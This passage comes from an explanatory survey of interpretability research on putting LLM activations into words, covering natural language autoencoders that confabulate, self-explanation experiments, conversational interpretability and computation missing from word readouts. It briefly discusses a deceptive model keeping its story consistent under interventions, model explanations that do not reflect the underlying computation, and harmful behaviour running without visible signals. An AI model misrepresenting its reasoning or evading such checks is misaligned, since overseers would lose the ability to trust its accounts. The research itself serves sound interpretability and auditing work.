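Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without prepared questions and answers. They train two language models together. The verbalizer receives a piece of activity h and writes a description of it in English. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to recover the activity. If ĥ is its attempt, then

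reward = −|h − ĥ|²

The description therefore encodes the activity, which may consist of thousands of numbers. But decoding it requires another language model, so the text is only part of the explanation's length. The text reads like ordinary English partly because both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes.

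*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A language model that saw only an autoencoder's description could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Yet for all four autoencoders, more than three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the text or had no support in it. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

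Wrong names like these may still help the reconstructor, because they convey that the passage is about someone's real name and perhaps roughly how it ends. The reward doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved.

The reward can also ignore true information. Suppose the activity is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. "It is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it is worth one bit. But left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess on average. For activity of length 1, the lowest expected error is

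2 − 2 × |average of the activity that fits the description|

This gives 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so Lek and colleagues also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activity. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, "horizontal" now favours right over up. On three models, this kept most of the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

A claim without support in the text may still be true of the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without retraining them, to twelve models that each had a secret word. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions in the text. Text inversion can't easily explain this, because the models never say the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and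 colleagues, 2026) described the difference between each such model and its original, and recovered the secret word for most of them.

These descriptions are good sources of hypotheses, but a reader can't tell from the text alone which claims to believe. Knowing that a description identifies the right activity doesn't help much with that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but a serial number would identify the activity even more reliably without explaining anything about the model.

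### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of interventions. In one task, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" while researchers replace some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. In another task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts what would happen without the hint.

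If models have privileged access to their own workings, a model should be better at this than a different model with the same training. The results for explaining Qwen3-8B support this. They show how often the explainer got both parts of its prediction right:

| Explainer | Replacing activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
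| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model did very badly, so asking a model why it gave an answer is a poor way to learn the reason. Training helped a great deal, and the trained explainers made claims that an intervention could refute. They still got more than a third of the predictions about replaced activity wrong.

The advantage may partly come from a shared format. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 49.7 out of 100 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6. The larger model's score rose to 33.8 when the researchers first matched the target's activity to its own. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the target. But a shared format can't explain the result for hints, because that task involves only text.

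Other studies disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Training improved both kinds of prediction, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models judged their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they judged other models' temperatures. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped to predict it better than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger.

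These results may be compatible. In the study that favoured self-explanation, the other models saw only inputs and outputs. The other model had trained on many examples of the target's behaviour in the study that found no advantage. An outsider who has studied a model closely may therefore be able to do as well as the model itself. For explanation, it matters little who makes the prediction as long as it is right. Li and colleagues themselves say that when the stakes are high, people must check a model's account of itself by more rigorous methods.

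### Explanation by conversation

A single answer may confuse the listener or tell them what they already know. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model help people understand it over several turns of conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and use this to decide what to explain next. For example, someone who knows the map of the invented countries needs to be told only that Mira Tolland lives in Vessin, while someone else also needs to be told where Vessin is.

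*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the resulting explanation is hard to reproduce because it depends on the course of the conversation. It also objects that a model's fluent reasons may not reflect the computation behind its answer. Kim and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that their method may miss important behaviour, and they think other methods may be better for high-stakes uses, such as auditing a model for deception. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end that people can share and criticise, though someone would still have to check the summary against the model.

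Conversation alone also seems to be a weak method, because the AI agents in the earlier experiment on fine-tuned models learned much less from ordinary questions than from differences in activity.

Kim and colleagues' most promising idea, which they call "open-model surgery", combines the two approaches. Researchers change a model's internal activity while discussing the effects with it. Suppose the direct network could talk and claimed to find people's countries by first finding their cities. Researchers could change Vessin's country during the conversation and ask about Mira Tolland again. The answer would stay the same, which would contradict the claim. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with every such change. Kim and colleagues propose this method but give no results for it.

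A simpler arrangement keeps the evidence separate from the conversation. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface in which a language model passes the user's question to specialised interpretability tools and then describes their results. The language model can still describe the results badly, but the user can check its description against the tools' output.

### Computation that doesn't show up in words

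All these methods put the answer into words, and some of what a model computes may have no words attached to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's activity is ready for it to put into words. The researchers worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

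J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Applying J to the activity at a given point gives a score for each word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity tends to make the model output, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues then split the activity for a concept into a part made up of a few such word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, yet it was responsible for most of what the model could report. When the model had silently chosen an item, such as a sport, replacing that item's word part with another's moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for replacing the remainder.

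The word part also matters for two-step questions. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions like this, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence for explanations that name an intermediate step, although a failed swap doesn't show that the step was absent. The method covers only single-token concepts, so it can miss something like "prompt injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to extend such readings to longer phrases.

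Other computation did not go through the words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with fixed-width lines to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no number words appeared in the readings, and swapping numbers made no difference. When they asked the model how long a line was, number words appeared and it answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65.

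The same happened with a passage in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the model was continuing the passage or naming a famous author who wrote in that language. Replacing it with "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

Any explanation that relies on asking the model questions has a problem, because a question can change how the model represents the information. When the model was asked about line length, it answered correctly, but the question also made it represent the length in a form it hadn't used while writing. The answer shows that the model has the information, but not how it used the information while writing. Anyone explaining the model should therefore query the components at work on the original task, and test them by intervention.

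In a summary of the research, Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't depend on the word part. If so, a model may be able to name Vessin as a step towards a country, but not describe how it looked up Vessin. But the evidence on recall is mixed. Removing the strongest word directions hardly affected scores on multiple-choice questions about facts, but considerably lowered scores on open-ended trivia questions.

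Safety researchers can't assume that everything important will appear in words either. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might run automatically if training has reinforced it often enough, without any words in the readings that reveal it.

But a model query can return a component's activity instead of words, and the explanation can use that activity as input to another component without translating it. Researchers could locate the signal that the model uses for line length, change it, and predict where the next line will break, even if they had no name for the signal. Likewise, an explanation of the combining network could be an instruction to take whatever the table of people returns and look it up in the table of cities. Someone who couldn't read any of the city names could still use it to correctly predict the effect of changing Vessin's country.
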